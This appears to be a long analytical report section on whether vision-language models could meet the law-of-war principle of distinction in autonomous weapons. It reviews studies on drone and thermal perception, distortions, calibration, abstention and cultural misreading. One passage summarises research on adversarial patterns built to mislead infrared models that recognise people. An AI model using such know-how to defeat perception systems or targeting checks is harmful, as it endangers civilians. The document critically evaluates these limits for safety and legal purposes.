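To fix a model's mistakes, an engineer needs to know whether it misread the scene or drew the wrong conclusion from what it saw. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, separated these two kinds of error by giving models the facts they should have been able to see. They used 1,162 pictures, half of indoor rooms and half of city driving, and had a list of the objects in each picture with their true sizes, distances and directions.

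Every model improved sharply when given this list along with the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had scored 47.7% from the picture alone, gained 30.3 points. Leading commercial models gained most on questions that took several steps, so they could evidently reason once they had accurate measurements. Open-weight models gained mainly on questions that required looking up only one fact, so they seem to have been weak at reasoning as well.

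Li and Yu also asked each model to write its own list and then use it. Most did worse than with the picture alone, because they relied on their own mistaken measurements instead of the picture. These were older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers switched off or restricted the reasoning modes of the commercial ones. But this would be a serious danger in a weapon that wrote a description of the scene at the start of an encounter and relied on it afterwards. If the weapon first described a man holding a broom as "man with rifle", it might go on treating the broom as a rifle even after a clearer view.

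The results on stacked boxes support the same conclusion. When Rim and colleagues gave three models the correct counts for the parts of a stack, the models' accuracy on the total rose from 14–18% to 77–81%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had little left to do except add.

More training is one remedy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, on simulated rooms, and its score on new simulated scenes rose from 46.9% to 76.3%, well above the human average. Its score on the real tables also rose, from 42.7% to 59.6%, without training on any real pictures. But specialized training doesn't always improve results on other tests. On OVO-S-Bench, 13 of 15 models that developers had adapted for video, spatial tasks or robots did worse than the general models they started from.

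Another remedy is to use other tools for the measuring, such as a laser scanner for distances and a separate program for counting people, and leave the language model to reason about the results. Li and Yu's experiment suggests that this could help a great deal, but it would not solve the whole problem, because the researchers had chosen which objects went on the list. In the street that Ramos describes, a list might give the exact position of the child, the parked cars and every doorway, but omit the freshly dug earth because nobody had programmed the scanner to report it. A model could reason perfectly from that list and still conclude that the child was playing.

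## From internet pictures to combat sensors

Vision-language models learn mostly from ordinary colour photographs, and most of the tests described so far used clear pictures taken at fairly close range. An autonomous weapon might have to rely on thermal images taken from a drone at night, through smoke. Engineers use the term "domain shift" for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

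Suppose that developers draw their training and test scenes from one distribution, P, and that the weapon meets scenes from another, Q. Write R_P for the model's error rate on scenes from P and R_Q for its error rate on scenes from Q. A large test measures R_P accurately, but people in the street depend on R_Q. Without further assumptions, the test guarantees only that

R_Q ≤ R_P + d(P, Q),

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the weapon's thermal pictures are unlike anything in the test, d is close to 1 and the guarantee is worthless. The model might still do well, but the test gives no assurance that it will.

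The meaning of a picture can change as well as its appearance. Suppose a weapon learned in one district that men in white pickup trucks were usually fighters. If farmers drive the same trucks in the next district, the weapon should classify the same picture differently there, and a better camera would not help it do so.

### People a few pixels tall

In VisDrone, a collection of drone images, the average person covers 0.044% of the frame, according to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025). That is equivalent to a square about 30 pixels wide in a frame of 1,916 by 1,078 pixels. The smallest people cover three pixels in total, too few for any model to detect a raised hand.

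Models also miss details that people can see. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about objects covering at most 1,024 pixels in driving, aerial and underwater scenes. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 59.0%, while people scored 82.5%.

Shrinking large pictures, as described earlier, can remove much of this detail. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) calculate that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 drone photo is only about 6 pixels wide by the time it reaches Claude. In November they reported results for 601 questions about small details in large photos. They sent the models each photo whole, then as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Tiles raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 72.4% to 83.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 80.5%. GPT-6.1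 Sol's rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, but mainly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected more than a third of the whole photos as too large.

Tiling takes more computing. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, mostly on drawings and artificial images. They recommend making each target at least one and a half tokens wide. If the picture is W by H pixels and the targets are m pixels across, showing all of it at that scale takes at least

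1.5² × WH / m² tokens.

For a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with targets 20 pixels across, that is about 11,700 tokens, nearly six times as many as Qwen3-VL normally uses for one that size. Targets half as wide would take four times as many tokens. This would be a heavy load for a weapon's small computer. Enlarging a picture also cannot restore detail the camera never recorded, so a drone whose camera records a person as three pixels has to fly closer or use a longer lens.

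### Looking down

A standing man seen from directly overhead is mostly a head and shoulders. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on drone photographs of vehicles taken from different heights and angles. It matched each vehicle across the photographs, so models could be asked, for example, to find a car from one picture in another. In November, GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, scored 59.9 out of 100 overall. It scored 77.5 on sizes and distances but only 38.8 on tasks about viewpoints and the circumstances in which the photo was taken. Models still struggled to identify exact vehicle types, and their scores varied with the drone's height and camera angle.

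A steeper view isn't always harder for models. *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning Embedded in Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2025) reports that all 14 models tested did worst with the camera tilted 45 degrees, and half did best with it pointing straight down. It suggests that training included few pictures taken at 45 degrees. In *AeroGround* (2026), which combined views from the air and the ground, average accuracy was almost the same for top-down views (35.3%) as for front views (35.8%). Unfamiliarity may therefore matter more than steepness, and more training can reduce it. In *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, Zhan and Yuan (2026) found that training open models on a large set of drone images closed much of their gap with commercial models.

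People also have trouble with aerial pictures. In *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), people averaged 80% over 19 kinds of question about drone images and videos, but scored only 42% and 29% on the two counting tasks, where guessing would get 20%. A commander who estimates from drone footage how many civilians are near a target could easily be wrong, even without relying on a machine to count them.

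### Heat instead of colour

A thermal camera records the heat that things give off, so people stand out at night but colours disappear. A white flag at the temperature of the air may look like any other cloth, and a red cross painted on an ambulance may be invisible.

*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel et al., February 2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. Most recent models could tell a thermal image from an ordinary photo, but they were worse than people at counting pedestrians. Some ignored the image when they couldn't work out the answer. One version of InternVL 3 often answered "11" when it couldn't count the people, and sometimes gave 37°C, normal body temperature, for any part of the body. A weapon that defaulted to typical answers would fail in unusual situations.

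The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, extra training on thermal images. The table compares it with people and with Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model they tested on temperatures.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL before training | Qwen2.5-VL after training | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people from a car (average error) | 3.55 | 1.85 | not reported | 1.73 |
| Counting people from a raised street camera (average error) | 0.89 | 0.55 | not reported | 0.30 |
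| Comparing the temperatures of two people's body parts (accuracy) | 44% | 58% | 74% | 84% |
| Estimating the temperature of a body part (average error) | 2.14°C | 1.03°C | 1.47°C | 2.04°C |

Training made the model almost as good as people at counting from a car and better than them at estimating temperatures, but it was still bad at comparing two people. The training data was the same kind as the test data, so training might help less with a different camera. The study also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

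### Fog, darkness and blur

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on ordinary pictures distorted in 133 ways. Most mild distortions did almost no harm. On the more visual of its two tests, severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by only 1.6 percentage points on average. A mild blur like frosted glass lowered them by 8.1 points, although the picture looked much less damaged to a person. Turning the picture upside down reduced scores by 10.3 points, which matters for a drone looking straight down, since people below it can appear either way up. Inverting the colours reduced them by 10.1 points, and many thermal sights make a similar change when the user switches hot objects from white to black.

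Each model's score fell by 26 to 34 points under its worst distortion, and the largest losses came mostly from resizing or warping the picture. Engineers might prevent some of these losses by changing the software that prepares images, without retraining the model.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found models fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because training pictures often contain them. But a model that does well on clear pictures may not be the best in bad weather. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related.

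Saxena and colleagues included fog, rain and heavy compression but not smoke or dust. Fog is an imperfect substitute for smoke, which can completely hide one doorway and leave the next one clear. Because they used still pictures, they also could not measure the effect of dropped video frames, which could hide a surrender just as the sparse video sampling described earlier could.

### Naming tanks

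Few published studies test general models on military targets. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether such models could recognise vehicles they had not been specially trained to identify. Two of the researchers worked at the US Army's research laboratory. A separate program drew a box around anything that might be a vehicle, and the vision-language model received the contents of the box and named them. "Scene understanding" meant little more than this, and the researchers did not ask the model what the people nearby were doing or whether an attack would be lawful.

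The team used three sets of pictures. ADAS has ordinary and thermal images collected for driver-assistance systems. DSIAC has 2,595 images of vehicles, mostly military, at distances of one to five kilometres. AIS has 200 computer-generated desert scenes. Without a list of possible answers, GPT-4o named 58.2% of the vehicles correctly on ADAS and 64.2% on AIS. Its ADAS score rose slightly, to 59.1%, when the team prompted it to describe the vehicle's features before naming it.

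Distance made much more difference. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o scored 69.2% on DSIAC at two kilometres and 34.2% at three to five kilometres. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy. The models often used different words from the official labels, so the researchers took the word a model used most often for each type of vehicle and apparently counted it as correct. A model that usually called personnel carriers tanks might have got credit for that answer.

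Reasoning can compound an error in perception. Shown a picture of a tank in simulated rain, GPT-4o called it a boat, citing a "curved hull" and the surrounding water. The explanation sounded sensible, but the model had used its knowledge of boats to explain an image it had misread.

GPT-4o is several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's scores on drone photographs are a better guide to current models, but they don't cover military vehicles. Newer research on military targets often involves much smaller shifts. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment with radar images of tanks and other vehicles. The training images were taken at an angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees, and the listed serial numbers suggest that the same individual vehicles appeared in both. A model could do very well on that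 test and still fail to recognize a muddy tank under a net.

### A commander that misplaces its own side

A model that directs other machines can pass its mistakes on to them. *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander* (Wang, Wu and Chen, July 2025) reports simulated battles between two teams of five ground vehicles. A vision-language model received an overhead picture of the whole 30-by-16-metre arena and described where the vehicles were. A small language model used this description to give each friendly vehicle an order, such as to attack, retreat or lure an enemy into an ambush. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training for this game.

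The system won 83% of its battles against a team that followed fixed rules and 80% against one trained by trial and error. Yet the researchers reported hallucination rates of 24% and 21% in its descriptions of the scene. It got positions wrong mainly where vehicles were close together, especially behind obstacles. In one battle, it gave the wrong coordinates for two of its own vehicles, which directly affected their next orders.

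It could win despite such mistakes because a plan to surround the enemy may work even if one vehicle is a metre out of place. But the arena contained no civilians, and no one could surrender. In a real street, a metre could be the distance between a gunman and the person beside him. We can therefore infer little about distinction from a high win rate, even though the same model's description of the scene would affect both.

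### When the enemy chooses the scene

Unlike fog, an enemy deliberately looks for a weapon's weaknesses. Armies paint tanks to match the ground, put out dummy tanks to draw fire, and mark vehicles to look like something else. The law allows much of this, although soldiers may not kill by pretending to be civilians or to surrender. Many of these tricks also fool people, and some may work even better on a model that relies on details a person would ignore.

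*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patterns designed to mislead models that interpret infrared images, with people as the main target category. The patterns were meant to disrupt the models' descriptions and answers as well as their object recognition.

An average hides this danger. Figures from Saxena and colleagues imply that Qwen3-VL-30B lost less than two percentage points on average over the 133 distortions, but 29 points on the worst one. If an enemy can create the worst situation at will, the weapon's error rate approaches its rate in that situation, however rare it was in the test. The distortions in this experiment were not attacks, and an enemy couldn't easily cause all of them, so the 29 points are only an illustration.

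Using several different models might offer less protection than hoped, because the most harmful distortions were largely the same for all of them. A successful trick could also work against every weapon with the same software until someone noticed and updated the software. Soldiers copy each other's mistakes too, but they don't all share one set of learned habits.

Defending against deception can endanger civilians. If fighters start moving ammunition in ambulances, an army may make its weapons less likely to treat a red cross as a sign of protection. The weapons would then miss fewer fighters, but real patients would be in more danger.

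### Training for the battlefield

Footage from real battles could train models on the cameras, viewing heights, smoke and damage they would encounter in combat, but it can be hard to find out what the footage shows. Drone video may show a strike on three men in a field but not who they were. If the operators mistook farmers for fighters and their report became the label, a model would learn to repeat the mistake, and its answer would count as correct in a test with labels from the same source. Footage is more reliable for teaching a model to recognise tanks through smoke than to recognise intentions.

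Synthetic data avoids the problem of unknown labels, because whoever creates a scene decides who is in it. *MonoIR-RS* (2026) describes training on ordinary aerial images that software had converted into artificial infrared ones. The best model's score for matching images with captions rose from 6.4% to 19.2%. After similar training, models that wrote captions always mentioned infrared features and mentioned colours less often. But nobody had checked by hand that the captions were correct, and artificial infrared is no substitute for a real sensor. A model might learn to use infrared terms in its captions without getting better at interpreting thermal images.

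More specialised data doesn't always help much. When Han and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on 11,226 questions about small objects, its scores rose by less than two percentage points. In Zhou and colleagues' test, VHM and GeoChat, two older models built for aerial and satellite images, scored below 10, far behind GPT-6 Astra. Their age and size explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that general progress can sometimes improve aerial vision more than specialised training on a weaker model.

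Combining sensors could make up for what each one misses. If an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each missed one person in ten, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same person only one time in a hundred. But a wall hides people from both cameras, and an enemy may also find a way to hide from both. A second sensor is also more useful for finding a person than for judging whether that person is a threat. Both cameras might show a man by the road holding something long without showing whether it is a rifle or a shovel.

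If real soldiers are the standard, as Heller proposes, the fair comparison is with a soldier looking through the same sensor. Shrivastava and colleagues found that people miscounted pedestrians in thermal road scenes by 1.7 on average, though they did not describe the participants as trained soldiers. A soldier with a thermal sight cannot see the colour of a flag either. But a soldier in the street can lower the sight, move closer or shout a question. Some drones could also move closer, and an army might risk a drone more readily than a soldier, but the drone would do this only if its software treated a poor view as a reason to look again.

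## Whether a model knows when it does not understand a scene

A drone can respond to a poor view by looking again only if its software detects that the view is poor. This ability matters legally because Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. A weapon could follow this rule without understanding every scene if it recognized the scenes it did not understand and held fire in them.

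States disagree about how much doubt should make an attacker presume that a person is a civilian, as Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan describe in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025). One state applies the rule only if "substantial doubt" remains after an attacker has assessed the available facts. Another weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Nobody demands complete certainty. Experts also differ over whether the rule covers doubt about what a person is doing. Soldiers may be sure that a man digging by a road is a villager and still not know whether he is burying a bomb. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt thinks an attacker could presume that he is, if the man chose to behave in a way that created the doubt.

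The ICRC considers these assessments qualitative and says a target profile cannot express them as numbers. That seems right for deciding how much doubt is too much, which people would have to do. But once they had set a threshold, the machine would only have to measure its own uncertainty correctly.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

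P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Abstention means declining to answer or act when confidence is below a threshold. A model's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold usually reduces the error rate among the remaining answers but also reduces coverage.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at deciding when to abstain. Suppose a model classifies 90% of the people in a town correctly and reports 90% confidence about every one of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate its mistakes from its correct answers. Researchers also use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation scores 100%, and confidence unrelated to correctness scores 50%.

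### Twenty fighters among 1,000 people

A fairly accurate weapon can still mark more civilians than fighters where fighters are rare. To see how far abstention could help, suppose a weapon observes 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It marks 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 28% of the people it marks are fighters.

Now suppose the system abstains when unsure, and this removes nine tenths of the false alarms and a fifth of the correct ones. About 15 fighters and five civilians remain as targets, so the share of fighters among them rises to about 76%. That is a large gain without any improvement in the classifier itself, but about one in four of the people the system would attack is still a civilian.

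To see what error rate a stricter standard would need, let π be the share of fighters in the population, t the share of fighters the weapon marks, and f the share of civilians it marks. Then

share of marked people who are fighters = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Here π is 0.02 and, after abstention, t is 0.76. For 99% of the marked people to be fighters, f would have to be about 0.00016, or one civilian wrongly marked in every 6,400. Even with abstention, the weapon in the example wrongly marks one civilian in 200.

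The result also depends on where the weapon is used. In a town with only two fighters per 1,000 people, fewer than a quarter of the people the same weapon marked would be fighters. A commander who knew this would have good reason to doubt each target, even if the software reported high confidence.

### Questions with no answer

Researchers test whether a model will decline to answer by asking it questions it cannot answer from a picture. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used three kinds of question, in which the correct answer was missing from the options, the options did not fit the question, or the question did not fit the picture. Most models of the time, including GPT-4V, had trouble with them.

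The wording of many of these questions showed whether they were answerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) reports that a simple trained program could tell about 90% of the time whether a question in a later version of the test was answerable, without seeing the picture. He and Chen then wrote new questions about ordinary photographs and removed those with obvious clues. Their test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. They first asked the models each question normally, then asked whether the picture contained enough information to answer it.

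| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, asked normally | Unanswerable questions identified, when asked to judge | Answerable questions accepted, when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The models could often detect that evidence was missing, but they seldom acted on this unless asked whether any was missing. A weapon's designers could include that question in every decision. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored high partly by rejecting most of the answerable questions too, and GPT-5.4 mini missed about one unanswerable question in ten.

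*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) found a similar weakness in larger models. It tested them on questions made unanswerable by hiding, degrading or contradicting the evidence. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined to answer 4.9% of the unanswerable college-level science questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. Adding a second agent to check Claude's answers raised its rate to 82.9% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%.

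The models were better at declining to answer when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory. With degraded or contradictory evidence, they tended to construct an answer that reconciled all of it. This is worrying for war, where a weapon would more often receive an image obscured by smoke or two conflicting reports than no information at all.

Neither test included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, show that the problem persisted in a recent small model, but the largest current models may do better.

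### Asking for confidence, or measuring it

Designers could also ask a model how sure it is. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence depends on its reasoning, using Qwen3-VL-4B and a version with extra training in calibration. When they hid part of the reasoning from either model, its stated confidence fell slightly, but when they hid all of it, confidence rose again. Confidence also did not consistently fall after a model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck".

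Calibration training made stated confidence even less responsive to changes in the reasoning. A model can achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right about a type of question, without assessing each case. A weapon's model might then report 90% confidence about every man beside a road, including the one in ten it misidentified.

The probabilities a model computes internally can be more informative than the confidence it states. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had Qwen2-VL-2B identify dishes in photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however badly Ferdous degraded the pictures. Under strong glare, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 69%, compared with 91% for the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

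In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues predicted a model's errors before it began to answer. They asked four open models factual questions about things in photographs, such as where an insect was native to, and trained probes on the models' internal states to predict several kinds of failure. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which summarises the share of a probe's picks that are correct as the threshold varies. For predicting whether a model that had recognised the subject would answer correctly, the best probe scored 62.7, against 29.6 for random guessing and 56.2 for the best method that waited for the answer.

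A second probe distinguished subjects the model didn't know from subjects it had stopped recognising because the researchers had degraded the picture. It scored 97.0, against 31.4 for guessing. This distinction would be useful in a weapon because a drone could fly closer if blur were the problem, but a sharper picture would not help if the model had never learned what a gesture meant. However, the researchers used artificial blur, noise and compression, and did not test natural causes of failure, such as a man being half hidden by a wall.

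Engineers can also alter a model's internal states. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) identified features that were active when the older model LLaVA-1.6 correctly declined to answer, then strengthened them and weakened those linked to answering. This improved abstention when the question did not fit the picture or the options did not fit the question, but helped less when the correct option was missing. They concluded that no single internal signal covers every reason for doubt. A weapon might therefore hold fire when smoke hid a man's hands, yet remain confident when his hands were visible but it misread what he was doing.

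### When the scene is unfamiliar

Domain shift can make a model overconfident because the same network produces both its answer and its confidence. If an unfamiliar thermal picture of a man with a shovel produces internal numbers close to those for a man with a rifle, the model may give a high confidence score to the label "armed". A probe has the same problem because it was also trained on familiar pictures.

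Ferdous found that in severe darkness, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, while its stated confidence remained at 0.87. The AUROC of its internal signal fell to 62%, which was not clearly better than chance with only 100 pictures. A standard correction that rescales confidence using clear pictures made calibration in the dark worse.

The researchers He and Chen trained a small model to use its internal signal when deciding whether to answer. The signal had an AUROC of 93% on their own test but only about 57% on two others. If the confidence scores for correct and false alarms follow two bell curves of equal width, the example of the 1,000 people assumed an AUROC of roughly 93%. At 57%, removing nine tenths of the false alarms would also remove about 85% of the correct ones. The weapon would then mark about three fighters and five civilians,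 so 37% of the people it marked would be fighters, instead of 76%.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to impose calibration from outside the model, called conformal prediction. Engineers could apply it to a weapon as follows:

1. They collect n people whom they know to be civilians and whom the model has not seen in training.
2. They give each person a score for how poorly the label "civilian" fits, such as one minus the probability the model assigns to it.
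3. They choose an acceptable error rate, α, and arrange the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In the field, the weapon may mark a person only if their score is above the cut-off.

On average, this procedure wrongly marks at most a fraction α of civilians, provided that new civilians come from the same source as those in the test. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Under it, a new civilian's score is equally likely to fall at any position in the order, so it has at most an α chance of falling above the cut-off. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but with a bad model the weapon would miss more fighters.

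For an error rate of one in 6,400, engineers would need at least 6,399 test civilians. With fewer, there would be no usable cut-off and the weapon could never fire. The guarantee is also only an average over all civilians, so the weapon could meet it while marking a much larger share of men carrying farm tools.

Domain shift violates the assumption. The error rate in the field could then be as high as α + d, by the inequality given earlier for test results, where d is the difference between the civilians in the test and those in the field. If d were only 1%, the guaranteed maximum error rate would rise from one civilian in 6,400 to about one in 98. Some versions of the method correct for shift, but they require engineers to know how the new scenes differ, which an enemy will try to hide.

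Limits on how a weapon is used can reduce its need to detect its own mistakes. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Commanders could restrict it to night use and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. These limits could work even if the drone were completely confident each time it misidentified a bus, but only because testers had already found the weakness.

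### The cost of holding fire

A self-driving car can often stop when it is uncertain, but if a weapon that protects people does nothing, they may die. Suppose such a weapon guards a clinic, and a truck approaches the gate without slowing down. The driver may be a bomber, or the brakes may have failed.

Let p be the probability that the driver is a bomber and B the number of people the bomb would kill. Suppose that firing would certainly stop the truck and kill only the driver. If the aim were simply to minimise innocent deaths, the weapon should fire when pB > 1 − p, or

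p > 1 / (B + 1).

With nine people at risk, the threshold would be 10%. Among drivers with exactly a 10% chance of being bombers, the weapon would kill nine innocent people for every bomber it stopped. It would kill as many innocent people as it saved, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that protects people in cases of doubt. Even the state that weighs doubt against the consequences of not attacking would probably want a higher threshold.

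In the example of the 1,000 people, a weapon that abstains fails to mark almost five of the 20 fighters instead of one. How much that matters depends on the weapon's job. If it is searching for fighters, a commander may be able to find the missed ones another way. At the clinic gate there may be no second chance, but a machine could first lower a barrier or sound a warning. False certainty can also be disastrous in defence, as it was when the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

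The model could also refer doubtful cases to a person. In the same example, it abstains on about 48 alarms, only four of which concern fighters. Schwarz and Renic mention people approving targets at a rate of 80 an hour. At that rate, checking the 48 alarms would take 36 minutes. That delay might be acceptable in a planned attack, but not when a truck is approaching a gate.

An enemy could also create doubt deliberately, for example by moving fighters through smoke or having them carry farm tools. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan warn that a side that exploits the presumption of civilian status cannot expect its opponent to give up all concern for its own soldiers.

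## Cultural differences in the signs that matter

A weapon that holds fire when uncertain can still harm people whose behaviour it misclassifies with high confidence. Many signs of whether someone is a threat vary from place to place, so an outsider can easily misread them. Men firing rifles into the air may be shooting at a helicopter or celebrating a wedding. A crowd walking behind a truck may be a militia or a funeral. A family that runs indoors when a patrol appears may be hiding a fighter, or may be afraid because of what the last patrol did. Even carrying a weapon can be ambiguous. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that civilians in failed states and civil wars may have to go armed and may look just like the fighters.

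The American soldiers who shot the girls cutting grass in Afghanistan made this kind of mistake when they took the bareheaded girls for men.

### Gestures

*Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models know which gestures cause offence in which countries. People misjudge gestures too. Richard Nixon offended South Americans with a double "OK" sign, and George H. W. Bush offended Australians with an inward-facing V sign.

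The test has 288 gesture-country pairs, drawn from 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people from the surrounding region judged each pair. The researchers showed vision-language models a photograph of the gesture, named the country and asked how offensive the gesture was there. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive pairs but correctly identified only 42% of the harmless ones. Describing the social setting made several models, including GPT-4o, even more likely to label harmless gestures offensive.

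The researchers also asked whether a gesture could be used with its American meaning in other countries, for example whether someone could cross their fingers to wish a person luck in Vietnam, where the gesture can be obscene. GPT-4o wrongly approved the gesture 82.8% of the time. It therefore overestimated offence when the question mentioned offence and underestimated it when the question mentioned good luck, so the wording apparently influenced its answers more than the country did. If a weapon's model had this fault, it might answer yes to both "Is this man threatening the patrol?" and "Is this man greeting the patrol?"

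Some models also did better on American gestures. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, was right 65% of the time about gestures in the United States and 48.3% of the time about gestures elsewhere. These models are now old, and recognising an offensive gesture is different from recognising a threat, so the figures are only indirect evidence about weapons.

### Which places the models know

Boulanin warned that culturally narrow training data could make a weapon misread people. Several tests have measured how uneven models' knowledge is.

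*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduces CulturalVQA, a test of 2,378 questions about photographs, which models answer in their own words. People from 11 countries wrote the questions to be easy for their compatriots and hard for outsiders. One question is what the feather on a man's head means, and the answer is that he is a chief. The paper contrasts CulturalVQA with Dollar Street, a set of 38,479 photographs of household items from around the world. Dollar Street tests only recognition, and a model could recognise a hoe in any country without knowing who would normally carry one at night.

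*CultureVLM* (2025) tested image recognition, cultural knowledge and reasoning about scenes. *MINERVA-Cultural* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 questions about 540 videos from 18 places. Local experts wrote the questions in their own languages and tried to make them hard for models.

| Test | Model | Where it did better | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awal and colleagues | GPT-4o | North America, 67–72% | Africa, 43–56% |
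| *CultureVLM* | LLaVA 1.5 7B | The Americas, 63.3% | Africa, 55.6% |
| *CultureVLM* | GPT-4o | The Americas, 90.9% | Africa, 88.7% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Korean, 64.3%; British English, 54.2% | Tamil, 31.6%; Telugu, 28.0% |

GPT-4o's performance varied widely between continents on one test and hardly at all on another, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions. A model may correctly answer questions about the famous monuments and festivals of every continent and still fail questions whose answers an Ethiopian would consider obvious.

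Local people scored 95.2% on the videos, against 45.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini trailed local people by 65 points on the Telugu videos, but it still trailed by 41 points on the British ones. Much of its difficulty probably came more from the length of the videos than from unfamiliar cultures. An automatic analysis of wrong answers from Gemini and GPT-5 attributed about three quarters of the errors to perception, such as looking at the wrong moment or object. These perception errors were 1.4 times as common for Arabic and Tamil as for English, Japanese, Spanish and Russian.

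### One detail that changes the meaning

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, September 2026) tests an ability closer to what a weapon would need. It uses 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, and each pair differs in one detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model must classify each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and gets credit only if it is right about both. Local people checked the labels, whereas Delphi's labels came mostly from white Americans.

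Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of the pairs right, GPT-5.2 22.7% and GPT-4o 16.3%. Random guessing would get about 11%. When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. It had evidently missed or misread many of the details in the pictures, but even with the details spelled out, it got more than half of the pairs wrong. The descriptions also made the task easier by leaving out everything irrelevant.

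Of the 21 models tested, 17 scored below their own overall average on Kenya, 17 on India, and 15 on the United States, while Egypt was among the easier countries. The results therefore don't show a simple divide between Western and non-Western countries. More than nine tenths of the pictures were artificial or artificially altered, and the leading models did worst on the real photographs.

Extra training on about 64,000 artificial pictures raised the score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The model gained most in southern Asia, south-eastern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Training can therefore reduce the unevenness, but the model still got most pairs wrong.

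Awal and colleagues found that scores for non-Western countries rose steeply during the first half of 2024, and GPT-4o's results on *CultureVLM* suggest that strong models had nearly closed the gap on some kinds of knowledge. But in the 2026 tests, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 still performed very differently from place to place. Neither the video test nor NormViz included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, which may do much better.

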